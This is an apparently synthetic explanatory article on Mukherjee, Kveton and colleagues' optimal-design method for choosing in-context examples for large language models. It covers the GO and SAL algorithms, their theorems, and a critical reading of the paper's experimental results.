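# Branislav Kveton's experimental design for choosing the examples shown to large language models

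## What problem does the work address, and where did it come from?

A large language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, each an input paired with its correct answer, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and the examples are called in-context or few-shot examples. For many tasks a person has to write the answers, and there are far more inputs than anyone can afford to label. In April 2024 Subhojyoti Mukherjee, then a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and five Amazon researchers, including Branislav Kveton, proposed choosing the inputs to label with optimal design, the statistical theory of choosing measurements so that the resulting estimates are as certain as possible.

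The main alternative to prompting is fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights on task data. Fine-tuning can take tens of thousands of examples, according to Mukherjee (2025), whose dissertation, *Adaptive Data Collection for Policy Evaluation, Multi-task Learning and LLM Alignment*, includes the work as a chapter. A prompt needs only a few examples, and it suits examples that are private or change over time. But small changes to a prompt can lower accuracy a good deal, so the choice of examples matters.

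In the dissertation's motivating example, a user gives a model three film titles, "Lion King", "Jungle Book" and "Tarzan", and asks for their common theme. "Disney animated movies", "Children's movies" and a connection with nature all fit. The titles alone don't show which theme the user has in mind, but a few other triplets that a person has labelled with themes would show the model what sort of theme to look for. A catalogue of only 1,000 films contains about 166 million triplets, so a person can label almost none of them, and the problem is to choose the ones worth labelling.

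The paper calls these candidates training examples, although they do not train the model in the usual sense, and calls the user's own triplet a test example. The budget is the number of training examples that may be sent to the labeller. Mukherjee gives two reasons for having a budget, which are that human labels cost money and that a prompt has limited room. If labels were free, one could label every candidate and then use the labels to choose which to put in the prompt. The method addresses the harder case, in which the examples must be chosen before they are labelled.

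In active learning, the algorithm chooses which inputs get labels. Other researchers had already applied it to prompts. Margatina, Schick and colleagues, in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, treated the choice of in-context examples as active learning over a single iteration. Mukherjee and Kveton's group instead pick one example at a time, using every earlier example and its label. Also in 2024, a second Amazon team, Mavromatis, Srinivasan and colleagues, addressed the same shortage of labels in *CoverICL*. They warn that selecting examples by uncertainty is unreliable when few labels exist, which is when Mukherjee's group wants to use it.

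The work is distinctive in its transductive aim, which is to predict particular known test examples rather than find a rule that holds for all inputs. Some earlier research on experimental design was also transductive. Yu, Bi and Tresp, in *Active Learning via Transductive Experimental Design* (2006), used the available unlabelled data to decide what to measure, and found that their method favours points that are both hard to predict and representative of the rest. In *Sequential Experimental Design for Transductive Linear Bandits* (2019), by Fiez, Jain and colleagues, the learner takes noisy measurements from one set of items to find the best item in another. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), by Hübotter and colleagues, generalises the problem to prediction targets that may lie outside the region where sampling is possible. The film example is such a case. The algorithm has to learn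 about the user's triplet from other triplets, because sending that triplet to the labeller would simply be asking a person to do the task.

### The formal problem

The problem involves $n$ training examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, all initially unlabelled, and $K$ test examples $x_{*,1}, \dots, x_{*,K}$. The two sets should resemble each other, for instance by coming from the same distribution. Each example is a vector of $d$ numbers. For a table of measurements, these are the measurements themselves. For text, they can be an embedding, which gives similar texts similar vectors. Labels follow $Y = f(x, \theta_*) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is an unknown function with parameter $\theta_*$ and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages to zero.

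The procedure runs for $T$ rounds, where $T$ is the budget. In round $t$, the algorithm picks a training example $X_t$ and a person supplies its label $Y_t$. The history $H_t$ consists of the $t-1$ pairs collected before round $t$. After the last round, the model answers each test example using a prompt that contains all of $H_{T+1}$.

No one tries to write down $f$. The language model stands in for it, as a distribution $p(y \mid x, H)$ over answers $y$ to an input $x$ when the prompt contains the history $H$. The algorithm may draw samples from this distribution and nothing more. It needs no weights, gradients or internal embeddings, so it can work with a model that a company offers only as a service. The objective is to choose the history that minimises

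$$\max_{k} \; \operatorname{tr}\big(\operatorname{cov}[\,Y_{*,k} \mid x_{*,k}, H_{T+1}\,]\big),$$

where $Y_{*,k}$ is the predicted label of test example $k$. The trace of a covariance matrix adds up the variances of the label's components, so for a single-number label the expression is just the variance. The maximum over $k$ makes the objective a worst-case one: the algorithm gets credit for helping the test example about which the model is least sure.

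Mukherjee measures uncertainty by variance rather than the more familiar entropy, for practical reasons. Entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over the model's possible answers, and it is high when the probability is thinly spread. Computing it requires the probabilities themselves, and estimating it from samples alone becomes hard when the label has many dimensions. The dissertation attributes this shortcoming to earlier prompt-selection methods by Diao and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Variance is much easier to estimate, because half the squared difference between two independent answers to the same question equals the variance on average.

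Variance can be computed only for answers that are numbers or vectors. "Disney animated movies" is neither, so the objective does not apply to the motivating example until someone decides how to represent themes as vectors.

The objective also differs from the goal the dissertation first states, which is to find a history that gives the test examples' labels high probability. It measures only how much the model's answers vary, and a model that names the same wrong theme every time has zero variance. Lower variance does bring higher accuracy in the simpler model used to derive and analyse the algorithms, but only experiments can establish whether it does in a language model.

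### The linear Gaussian model

Suppose that the label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, $Y = x^\top \theta_* + \varepsilon$, and that the noise is Gaussian with known variance $\sigma^2$. Before any labels arrive, beliefs about the weights $\theta_*$ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\theta_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. After $t-1$ labels they are still Gaussian, with a covariance $\hat\Sigma_t$ and a mean $\hat\theta_t$ that satisfy

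$$\hat\Sigma_t^{-1} = \Sigma_0^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{s<t} X_s X_s^\top, \qquad \hat\Sigma_t^{-1}\,\hat\theta_t = \Sigma_0^{-1}\theta_0 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{s<t} Y_s X_s.$$

The variance of the label at a test example $x_*$ is then $x_*^\top \hat\Sigma_t x_* + \sigma^2$. The first term is the posterior variance, the uncertainty that remains in the prediction given the labelled examples. The second is the noise variance, which more labelling cannot reduce. If the model's assumptions hold, the posterior variance is also the expected squared error of the best prediction of $x_*^\top \theta_*$, so a more certain prediction is also more accurate on average.

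The labels $Y_s$ appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the covariance. They therefore affect the prediction, but its uncertainty depends on which inputs were labeled and how noisy labels are. Similarly, when fitting a straight line, two readings taken far apart determine the slope more precisely than two taken close together, whatever their values.

For example, with two features, $\Sigma_0$ equal to the identity matrix and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the test example $x_* = (1, 0)$ has a variance of 1 before any labelling. Labelling a training example at $(0, 1)$ leaves that variance at 1, because the new label concerns only the second feature. Labelling one halfway between the two directions, at $(1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2)$, reduces it to 0.75, and labelling one at $(1, 0)$ reduces it to 0.5. A method can compute these variances before requesting a label, so it can use them to decide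 which example to label.

The same property means that labels in the linear model cannot change which example is worth labelling next, so one could choose all $T$ examples before collecting any labels, even though the paper calls the procedure adaptive. In the dissertation, Mukherjee acknowledges this about a related method that applies optimal design to human preferences. Its design does not depend on the feedback, so "our algorithms are not adaptive". A language model may behave differently, because a surprising label in the prompt could make its next answers more or less scattered. Of the paper's two algorithms, GO computes uncertainty from the linear formula, while SAL estimates it by sampling the language model.

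### G-optimal and D-optimal design

The classical theory describes a plan of measurement by proportions. A design $\pi$ assigns a share $\pi(i)$ of the measurements to each candidate $x_i$, and the resulting information matrix is $V_\pi = \sum_i \pi(i)\, x_i x_i^\top$. Two ways of scoring a design matter here:

- A G-optimal design minimises $\max_i x_i^\top V_\pi^{-1} x_i$, which is the largest prediction variance over the candidates, up to a factor for the noise and the number of measurements.
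- A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $V_\pi$, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true parameters plausibly lie.

Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria have the same optimal designs. Their theorem, which Mukherjee restates and extends, also shows that the smallest achievable maximum is exactly $d$, the number of features. At least one optimal design uses no more than $d(d+1)/2$ distinct points. The equivalence is useful because the determinant is easier to optimise than the maximum. It also explains why the dissertation can call its preference-label method D-optimal in one place and G-optimal in another.

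A straight line has two parameters, intercept and slope, so $d = 2$. If measurements can be taken anywhere between −1 and 1, the best design under both criteria puts half of them at each end. The scaled prediction variance is then 1 in the middle and 2 at the ends, and the theorem gives the same maximum of 2.

The equivalence holds when the points measured are the same as the points predicted. In the prompt problem they differ, because the maximum runs over test examples while the measurements come from training examples. Suppose we only want to predict the height of the line at 1. Taking every measurement there gives a scaled variance of 1, half that of the two-ended design at the same point, but we learn nothing about the slope. A transductive learner accepts that loss in return for a more precise prediction at the point of interest.

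Proportions are also a poor fit for small budgets. In the paper's experiments, $T$ is 5 and no training example gets more than one label. Even with four features, the classical bound allows an optimal design to spread over ten points. The paper therefore applies Kiefer and Wolfowitz's G-optimal criterion to whole examples, one at a time. The theorem's guarantees do not carry over, so the algorithms need their own analysis.

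### Authors and versions

The project began as an internship. Subhojyoti Mukherjee's personal web page lists a full-time internship at Amazon's AWS AI group in the summer of 2023, with "Active In-Context Learning with LLMs" as the research area. Kveton hosted it together with Yifei Ma, Anusha Lalitha, Ge Liu, Aniket Deshmukh and Anoop Deoras, and all except Deoras became co-authors of the paper. Amazon extended the internship part-time until February 2024. Kveton had also hosted Mukherjee as an intern at Adobe Research in 2018.

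Kveton came to the problem from bandits, a framework in which an algorithm learns to act well through repeated trials, and had already published on optimal design. A 2022 paper with Ruihao Zhu applied it to learning from logged data. Kveton worked at Amazon from 2021 to 2024 and then returned to Adobe, according to the Adobe Research staff page *Branislav Kveton*. The same page describes choosing informative examples for fine-tuning as another problem that optimal design can solve. Mukherjee joined Adobe Research in March 2025.

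The paper has two versions. The first, from April 2024, is titled *Experimental Design for Active Transductive Inference in Large Language Models* and centres on a single target point, the input whose label the model must predict. The second, from May 2024, is titled *Optimal Design for Adaptive In-Context Prompt Design in Large Language Models*. It renames the framework "active in-context prompt design" and works with a set of $K$ test examples throughout. This version became chapter 8 of Mukherjee's dissertation, where the review of related work still includes an explanation of the old name.

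Neither version seems to have appeared at a conference or workshop. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the paper only as a preprint on its page *Branislav Kveton*. The dissertation's table of chapter venues gives a conference for five of the seven research chapters. The entry for this chapter, written almost a year after the paper's first version, is "Technical Report".

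## How do the two algorithms choose examples, and what is proved about them?

GO, the greedy G-optimal algorithm, builds the prompt one example at a time. In each round it goes through the training examples that still lack labels and calculates how uncertain the predictions for the test examples would be if a person labelled that one. The example that leaves the least uncertainty goes to the labeller. Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Design for Active Transductive Inference in Large Language Models*, write the choice in round $t$ as

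$$I_t = \arg\min_{i \in U_t}\; \max_{k}\; x_{*,k}^\top\big(\hat\Sigma_t^{-1} + x_i x_i^\top\big)^{-1} x_{*,k},$$

where $U_t$ is the set of examples still unlabelled and $\hat\Sigma_t$ is the covariance from the linear Gaussian model. The formula treats the noise variance as 1.

Labelling one more example adds a matrix of rank one inside the bracket, so the Sherman–Morrison formula can update the inverse without starting again. It gives the new variance at a test example $x_*$ as

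$$x_*^\top\hat\Sigma_t x_* \;-\; \frac{(x_*^\top \hat\Sigma_t x_i)^2}{1 + x_i^\top \hat\Sigma_t x_i}.$$

The second term is the amount by which the label reduces uncertainty. Its numerator is the squared covariance between the predictions at the candidate and at the test example, given the labels so far. Its denominator is the variance of the candidate's label, including noise. The reduction can't be negative, so under this model another label never increases uncertainty. Because the covariance is squared, a candidate that points directly away from the test example reduces uncertainty as much as one that points towards it.

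### A worked example

In a simple case with one test example at $(1, 0)$, an identity prior and unit noise, the candidates are $a = (0.8, 0.6)$, an exact duplicate of $a$, and $b = (0.6, -0.8)$. Before any labelling, the variance at the test example is 1.

| Candidate | Inner product with the test example | Variance if labelled first | Variance if labelled after $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.8 | 0.68 | – |
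| Duplicate of $a$ | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.573 |
| $b$ | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

GO labels $a$ and then $b$. A nearest-neighbour rule, which picks the examples with the largest inner product with the test example, labels $a$ and then its duplicate. The duplicate is more similar to the test example than $b$ is, but its label mostly repeats the information in the label of $a$.

The same thing happens with text. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that asks how old Michael Jordan is and how many children he has. The two nearest neighbours in the data are both about his age, while the paper's algorithm, SIFT, picks one sentence about his age and one about his children. SIFT selects text for fine-tuning rather than for prompts. Its rule is the same as GO's for a single test example, except that SIFT may select the same item again.

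They also work out when a second, unrelated candidate beats a repeat of the first. For vectors of length 1, a candidate at right angles to the first pick wins if its squared similarity to the test example exceeds $\lambda/(2+\lambda)$ times that of the first pick, where $\lambda$ is the noise variance. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 1 and the first pick's squared similarity is 0.64, so the threshold is about 0.21, and $b$ wins with 0.36. Above a noise variance of about 2.57, the duplicate would win, because a second reading of a very noisy label is then more informative than a first reading of a less relevant one. The variety of examples GO puts into a prompt therefore depends on the assumed noise level. Rescaling the feature vectors while keeping the same prior has the same effect as changing the noise, so this preprocessing step can also change which examples GO chooses.

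GO chooses examples without using labels, but it needs a feature vector for every training and test example. For text, Mukherjee and colleagues use embeddings of 768 numbers from a model called Instructor. The running time is $O(Kd^2nT)$ for $K$ test examples, $d$ features, $n$ candidates and a budget of $T$. With 20 test examples, 768 features, 1,000 candidates and a budget of 5, that is about 59 billion elementary operations, a small job for an ordinary computer. The language model runs only after the prompt is complete.

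### SAL

SAL, or simulation-based active learning, lets the labels collected so far affect the next choice. It replaces GO's formula with trial runs of the language model itself. For each candidate in a round it takes these steps:

1. Ask the model to label the candidate, with the examples labelled so far in the prompt.
2. Add the candidate and this simulated label to the prompt.
3. Ask the model for two independent answers to each test example.
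4. Square the difference between the two answers. For vector answers, add up the squared differences of the components.

SAL repeats this $m$ times and averages the squared differences for each test example. The candidate's score is the largest of these averages. SAL asks the person to label the candidate with the lowest score, adds that real label to the prompt, and discards the simulated ones.

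In a linear Gaussian model, SAL estimates the quantity that GO computes. The simulated label changes the mean of the model's answers but not their variance, and subtracting one answer from the other removes the mean. With a single test example, the difference has mean zero and variance $2(x_*^\top \hat\Sigma_{t,i}\, x_* + \sigma^2)$, where $\hat\Sigma_{t,i}$ is the covariance after labelling candidate $i$. The expected score is therefore twice the sum of GO's quantity and the constant $\sigma^2$, so the two algorithms rank candidates identically if SAL averages over enough simulations. In the second round of the worked example, the expected scores are 3.00 for $b$ and 3.15 for the duplicate. Mukherjee and colleagues accordingly describe SAL in linear models as "an inefficient implementation of GO".

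SAL could do better than GO where the linear model is wrong, because it can detect when an example makes the language model's answers steadier or more erratic for reasons embeddings don't capture. But its simulated labels come from the same language model the examples are meant to help, so if that model is badly wrong about a candidate, SAL measures the effect of a wrong label.

Each SAL simulation takes one call to the model for the candidate's label and two for every test example. With 20 test examples, one simulation per candidate and a budget of 5, scoring a pool of 100 candidates would take about 20,000 calls. To reduce this, the experiments use GO to pick the five most promising candidates in each round and run SAL only on those, which takes 1,000 calls for test answers and 25 for simulated labels. SAL doesn't need feature vectors on its own, but the tested version does because it relies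 on GO, and it can choose only from GO's top five.

### Why the usual guarantee for greedy selection fails

Finding the best set of $T$ examples would mean comparing every possible set, which is impractical for a large pool. Greedy selection is often a reliable substitute. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that it achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement if returns diminish, meaning that adding other items to the set never makes an item worth more. For a quantity to be minimised, such as variance, this property is called supermodularity.

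GO's objective doesn't have it. The paper's counterexample uses points from the earlier illustration of the linear model: the test example $(1, 0)$ and the candidates $x_1 = (1/\sqrt2, 1/\sqrt2)$ and $x_2 = (0, 1)$. Alone, $x_2$ leaves the variance at 1 and $x_1$ reduces it to 0.75, but adding $x_2$ after $x_1$ brings it down to 0.714. So $x_2$ is worthless by itself and useful in company. A receipt for a coffee and a cake works the same way: the price of the cake reveals nothing about the price of the coffee until you have a receipt for the two together. (The printed proof gives the last change as +0.0357 when it should be −0.0357. As printed, the inequality would satisfy the definition of supermodularity. With the sign corrected it violates it, and the lemma stands.)

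The loss is small in that example, but it can be large. Suppose that labels are noiseless, the budget is 2 and the test example is $(1, 0, 0)$. The candidates are $(0.4, 0, 0.917)$, $(0.3, 0.954, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. A greedy rule takes the first, which reduces the variance most on its own, then the second, and ends with a variance of 0.78. Choosing the second and third would have reduced the variance to zero.

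Having several test examples adds another difficulty, because GO scores a candidate by the highest variance left among the test examples. Suppose two test examples are at right angles and each of two candidates matches a different one. Labeling one candidate leaves the maximum variance at 1, and it falls to 0.5 only after both are labeled. In the first round, GO therefore scores either candidate the same as one that is useless for both test examples.

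Weaker guarantees exist for related problems. *Approximate Supermodularity Bounds for Experimental Design* (2017) covers two other criteria, the mean squared error and the largest eigenvalue of the error covariance. Both are approximately supermodular, and the guarantee for greedy selection approaches the usual 63% as measurements get noisier. Some evidence also suggests that the problem is mild in practice. When Hübotter and colleagues ran SIFT on the Pile, a large collection of text, the gain from each further selection shrank as the set grew. This is consistent with diminishing returns but doesn't prove the property, which has to hold for every possible set, not only the ones the algorithm builds.

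### Theorem 1: how far GO reduces the variance

Without supermodularity, Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound by assuming that the training examples fall into two well-separated groups. All vectors have length 1, the prior covariance is the identity and the noise variance is 1. The conditions of Theorem 1, as the paper's second version numbers it, are then:

- There is a "close" group of more than $T$ examples. Any two vectors in it, including the test example's, have an inner product of at least $\alpha$.
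- The remaining examples have inner products of at most $\beta$ with the close ones, and $\beta \ge 1 - \alpha^2$.
- The budget satisfies $T \le \alpha^2 / \big((\beta + \sqrt2)\,\beta d\big)$.

Under these conditions, the variance after $T$ labels is at most

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2 T + 1} + (1 - \alpha^2).$$

With 10 features and $\beta = 0.01$, the smallest permitted $\alpha^2$ is 0.99. The theorem then applies to budgets of up to 6, and for $T = 6$ it guarantees that the variance is at most about 0.154. This bound is strong because labelling the test example itself six times would give a variance of 0.143.

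However, the conditions tighten quickly as the number of features grows. For 768-dimensional embeddings and a budget of 5, $\beta$ can be no larger than about 0.00018, so close examples need pairwise inner products of about 0.9999, which means they must lie within 0.8 degrees of one another. Everything else in the pool must lie almost exactly at right angles to them. A real collection of texts will have many examples at angles between these two extremes.

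If there are several test examples, the close group must be close to every one of them. Any two test examples must then be within about 1.6 degrees of each other, so in practice the theorem covers only one test example and its near-copies. Test examples from two different classes are very unlikely to meet this condition.

Kveton and his coauthors describe the bound as a near-optimal $O(1/T)$ decrease, which they get by setting $\beta = 1/(4dT)$ and $\alpha = \sqrt{1-\beta}$. With these settings, a larger budget requires a tighter close group. For a fixed pool, the term $1 - \alpha^2$ does not shrink as more labels are collected, and the condition on $T$ eventually rules out a larger budget.

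Theorem 1 also gives no reason to prefer GO to simpler rules. Its proof first shows that labelling any $T$ close examples achieves the bound, and then that GO chooses only close examples. Only the second step needs the limit on $T$. A nearest-neighbour rule gets the same guarantee without that limit, because every close example has a larger inner product with the test example than every distant one. The theorem also excludes pools like the one in the worked example, where GO did better by choosing $b$, a candidate of middling similarity. The case for GO over nearest neighbours therefore has to rest on examples of that kind and on experiments.

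### Theorem 2: how many simulations SAL needs

Theorem 2 concerns the accuracy of SAL's scores in the linear model. For a given round, candidate and test example, the average of $m$ squared differences lies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, between

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}} \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{m}$$

times its expected value. The authors add that if $m \ge 8\log(1/\delta)$, the score is between half and two and a half times what it should be. For 95% confidence that means at least 24 simulations. By their own inequality, though, 24 simulations give a lower factor of 0.29, and it takes 48 to reach one half. Those figures are for a single score. A round with five candidates and 20 test examples involves 100 of them, and the standard way of covering all 100 at once raises the minimum from 24 to 61.

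The experiments use $m = 1$. The lower limit is then negative, so the theorem does not guarantee that a low score means low variance.

Even 24 simulations, which give scores accurate to within a factor of about two, don't guarantee that SAL chooses the right example. The expected scores of $b$ and the duplicate in the worked example differ by only 5%. With one simulation each, SAL would pick $b$ over the duplicate about 51% of the time, and reaching 95% would take nearly 5,000 simulations per candidate. A language model's answers may separate good candidates from bad ones more sharply than this, but the theorem doesn't imply that they do. The paper's statement that SAL and GO are equivalent is true in the limit of many simulations. With one simulation on a shortlist of five, SAL in a linear model is closer to choosing at random from GO's top candidates.

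### A more general convergence result

*Transductive Active Learning* (NeurIPS 2024) does not use the two groups. It models the unknown function as a Gaussian process, a family that includes the linear model and many curved functions. One of its two selection rules, VTL, resembles GO, but it picks the measurement that most reduces the sum of the variances at all prediction targets, while GO picks the one that most reduces the largest variance at any target. VTL may also measure the same point repeatedly, which is the only difference between the two rules when there is a single target.

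The main theorem there shows that the variance at each target falls towards a floor, which is the uncertainty that would remain if you knew the function perfectly at every point available for measurement. In a linear model with an identity prior, the floor is the squared length of the part of the target's vector that lies outside the span of the candidates, so it is zero when the target lies within that span. The excess over the floor shrinks at a rate of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ measurements, or $1/n$ for targets you can measure directly.

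This account of what labelling can and can't achieve is much more natural than Theorem 1's, but it has two limitations. First, it assumes diminishing returns, a property that GO's objective can lack even with one test example. An appendix relaxes this assumption by adding a penalty for combinations of measurements that are worth more together than apart. Second, the result concerns the long run. Hübotter and colleagues state a version for one target with explicit constants. For 768 features, five examples and unit noise, its bound on the excess variance is above 300,000, although the variance starts at 1.

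The optimality of GO's individual choices, Theorem 1, and the agreement between SAL and GO are all results about linear models with Gaussian noise. A second theorem in *Transductive Active Learning* bounds the actual prediction error for any fixed function that is smooth enough, linear or not, but the predictor in that theorem is a Gaussian process fitted to the labels. None of these results bounds the error of a language model that reads five labelled examples in its prompt.

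## Do the chosen examples make language models more accurate?

The chosen examples usually make language models more accurate in Mukherjee and colleagues' own experiments. GO or SAL matches or beats every rival method in most of the tests, sometimes by a wide margin. But the tests are small, and some of the published numbers don't fit the stated design. In the April version, most of the gain disappears when the test examples come from two classes instead of one.

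### What the May version tested

The May 2024 version uses three openly available models, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-13B and Falcon-40B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. Each method chooses five examples to label, and its score is the model's error with those five in the prompt. The stated design is ten trials with 20 test examples each. The datasets already include the answers, so nobody labels examples during the experiments. The simulation reveals an example's answer when a method chooses it.

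The tasks are of four kinds:

- In the tabular tasks, the model reads a row of numbers as text. Four datasets have classes as answers (the species of an iris, whether a banknote is genuine, which way a scale tips, the state of a thyroid). Two have numbers as answers, one about football players and one about the performance of computer processors.
- In the grid tasks, the model rearranges the numbers in a 4-by-4 grid. These are simplified puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). One task mixes grids whose central numbers move out to the corners with grids whose corner numbers move in to the centre. The other mixes clockwise and anticlockwise rotations.
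- In the sequence tasks, the model adds a fifth number to a list of four. In one of them, the new number is the last one plus 1 if the list is odd, and the last one minus 1 if it is even.
- In the text tasks, the model names the genre of a film, the theme that two films share, or the kind of thing a name refers to. The group built these three datasets itself, each with five classes and only 100 items.

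GO and SAL were tested against four other ways of choosing examples. Uniform picks them at random. Greedy-NN picks the candidate that has the largest inner product with any test example. Least picks the candidate for which the model's most likely answer has the lowest probability, and Max-Entropy picks the one for which the model's probability is spread most evenly over the possible answers.

Least and Max-Entropy follow an old practice in active learning of labelling the examples that are hardest for the model. Diao and colleagues applied this to prompts in 2023 with Active-Prompt, in which people write worked answers to the questions on which the model is most uncertain. The May version also cites *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Feng and Tan, 2022) for the entropy baseline, although that paper's own method is a selection policy trained by reinforcement learning.

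Uniform, which chooses examples at random, is a stronger baseline than it sounds. *ActiveLLM* (Bayer, Lutz and Reuter, 2026) lists earlier attempts to choose training data for BERT and similar small language models, and several of these had mixed results compared with random choice.

Of the four baselines, only Greedy-NN uses the test examples. GO could therefore beat the other three because it also uses them, even if its variance formula isn't a good way to do so.

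### Wins and losses

The May version's results allow 31 comparisons, each on one task with one model. The better of GO and SAL matches or beats all four baselines in 26 of them, and each algorithm on its own does so in 21. If all six methods were equally good and never tied, GO or SAL would come first in about ten comparisons, and either one alone would beat the four baselines in about six. The comparisons aren't independent, because the same datasets recur with different models, and ties count in favour of GO and SAL. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain these results.

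The figure of 26 slightly overstates the method's performance, because nobody can know in advance which of the two algorithms will do better. Both algorithms score 21, so there is no reason to make SAL's many calls to the language model, at least with the single simulation per candidate used in these tests.

Some of the gaps are large. On the grid task ARC-1, SAL's error was 0.15 and Uniform's was 0.45. With Vicuna on the banknotes, SAL's error was 0.10 and Uniform's was 0.40. But with Mistral, GO did worse than Uniform on both the thyroid data, where its error was 0.55 against 0.44, and the banknotes. GO chooses examples without using the language model, so given the same pool and test examples it would send the same banknotes to the labeller for any model. Whether its choices help depends partly on which model is given them.

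Neither version lists a prompt with no examples among its methods. Such a prompt would show how much the five labels contributed. For the tabular tasks, a linear model fitted to the same five labels would also have been a natural comparison, since GO's formula assumes a linear model.

### Numbers that do not fit the stated design

Many of the gaps between methods are no larger than the spreads printed beside the means. The May version never defines those spreads. They could be standard deviations, which describe how much single trials vary, or standard errors, which describe how precisely the trials estimate the mean. With ten trials, the standard deviation is about three times the standard error.

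On the grid and sequence tasks, several of the spreads equal the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong outcome, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for an error rate of $p$, or about 0.50 when $p$ is 0.45. If each trial averaged over 20 independent test examples, the standard deviation would be only about 0.11. So each trial seems to have had one all-or-nothing outcome. But the mean of ten such trials would have to be a multiple of 0.1, so it could not be 0.45.

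Twenty trials with one test example each would fit both the means and the spreads, and that is the setup the April version describes for these tasks. The Vicuna results have a similar problem, since 39 of their 42 classification entries fit five trials with two test examples each. These mismatches remain unexplained, though a misstated setting or results carried over from an earlier run could account for them, and nothing in either version suggests anything worse.

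The strength of the evidence depends on the number of answers behind each figure. Under the stated design, the Vicuna banknote result is 20 errors against 80, out of 200 answers each, a gap that chance is very unlikely to produce. If there were instead five trials of two test examples each, the result would be one error against four, out of ten answers each, and two equally good methods would differ by that much about 30% of the time. If the ARC-1 figures come from 20 single outcomes, the result is three errors against nine, and two equally good methods would differ by that much about 8% of the time.

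The May version's sample is small, so its individual results deserve little weight. The overall count of wins is more persuasive, because a small sample adds noise to every method's results but doesn't by itself favour GO or SAL.

### One class or two

The results in the April version are easier to interpret. It tests only Falcon-40B, but it averages over 20 runs and labels the spreads as standard errors. The model answers the test examples after every new label, and the score is the sum of its errors over all rounds, so a method benefits from finding a good first example as well as a good final prompt.

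The April version has two settings for each classification dataset, one where all the test examples belong to one class and one where they come from two classes. The table gives the cumulative errors, with standard errors between about 0.2 and 1.0.

| Dataset | Uniform, one class | GO, one class | SAL, one class | Uniform, two classes | GO, two classes | SAL, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
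| Iris | 9.05 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 8.79 | 8.93 | 8.93 |
| Banknotes | 10.95 | 8.32 | 8.25 | 10.57 | 10.80 | 10.40 |
| Balance | 12.40 | 9.78 | 9.03 | 12.86 | 11.79 | 12.75 |
| Thyroid | 11.53 | 7.47 | 7.88 | 12.19 | 10.75 | 11.12 |
| Film genre | 12.05 | 8.40 | 8.25 | 11.88 | 11.55 | 11.18 |
| Film theme | 15.07 | 11.20 | 11.55 | 14.51 | 14.06 | 14.25 |
| Entity type | 13.40 | 9.32 | 10.15 | 12.66 | 11.69 | 12.29 |
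| Mean | 12.06 | 8.80 | 8.88 | 11.92 | 11.37 | 11.56 |

With one class, GO makes 27% fewer errors on average than random choice (Uniform), and fewer on every dataset. With two classes, it makes 5% fewer on average, and does slightly worse than Uniform on iris and banknotes. The group counts GO and SAL as the top two methods in 16 of its 20 tasks, but its tables show this in only 14. Five of the six exceptions are two-class tasks.

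The banknote results suggest a reason for the difference. The model had to classify notes as forged or genuine, and every method's error was between 10.40 and 10.80. If these runs lasted 20 rounds, as the appendix states for the grid and sequence tasks, Falcon-40B was wrong slightly more than half the time, about as often as random guessing. That would mean the model wasn't telling forged notes from genuine ones, whichever examples it saw.

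Yet with one class, GO reduced the error to 8.32. This is probably because GO fills the prompt with notes that resemble the test examples and mostly share their label, and the model then repeats the most common label. This works when every test example has the same label but does little for a mixed batch.

The gain can still matter to a user with a single question, who is always in the one-class setting. But anyone who wants predictions for a varied set of inputs, the problem the May version describes, should expect results closer to those in the right-hand half of the table.

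The April version also has a baseline called D-opt, which ignores the test examples and draws each example at random from a D-optimal design over the unlabelled pool. With two classes, its mean error was 11.64, compared with 11.37 for GO, so choosing examples to suit particular test examples brought almost no benefit over covering the pool well.

The evidence is stronger outside classification. On the processor data, where the four test examples are random, GO's cumulative squared error was 17,500, against 29,900 for D-opt and 36,700 for Uniform. Those gaps are several times the standard errors. On the grids that expand or contract, SAL scored 1.00 and GO 1.50, while Uniform scored 3.60.

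The grids happen to suit GO very well. An expanding grid has numbers only in the centre and a contracting grid only in the corners, so the two kinds are at right angles as vectors of 16 numbers. GO's formula therefore gives no value to a label for the wrong kind of grid. Greedy-NN would also choose only the right kind, but it scored 2.55, so GO's lead must come from which relevant grids it chose, or from noise.

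### A weak nearest-neighbour rival

Greedy-NN is the most important comparison for judging GO's formula, because both methods have the same information about the test examples. It did badly in April, often worse than random choice. On iris its error was 13.43 in both settings, about what guessing among the three species would give over 20 rounds.

Part of the problem is probably that the baseline, Greedy-NN, measures similarity by inner product, which grows with the length of a vector as well as with its closeness in direction. For a test example at $(1, 1)$, an exact copy scores 2 and a candidate at $(5, 0)$ scores 5. On raw measurements, Greedy-NN will therefore tend to choose the largest flowers for every test example. GO's formula divides by a term that grows with the candidate's length, which removes most of this effect, and GO chooses the copy in this example.

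A nearest-neighbour rule that used ordinary distance, or vectors scaled to the same length, would have been a fairer comparison. The April appendix adds a variant called Greedy-NN-max-mean, which also did worse than GO and SAL. Vector length may not fully explain Greedy-NN's poor results, since it also did worse than Uniform on film genres, where the vectors are text embeddings. With two classes, however, Greedy-NN was the best method on film themes, the task closest to the group's motivating example.

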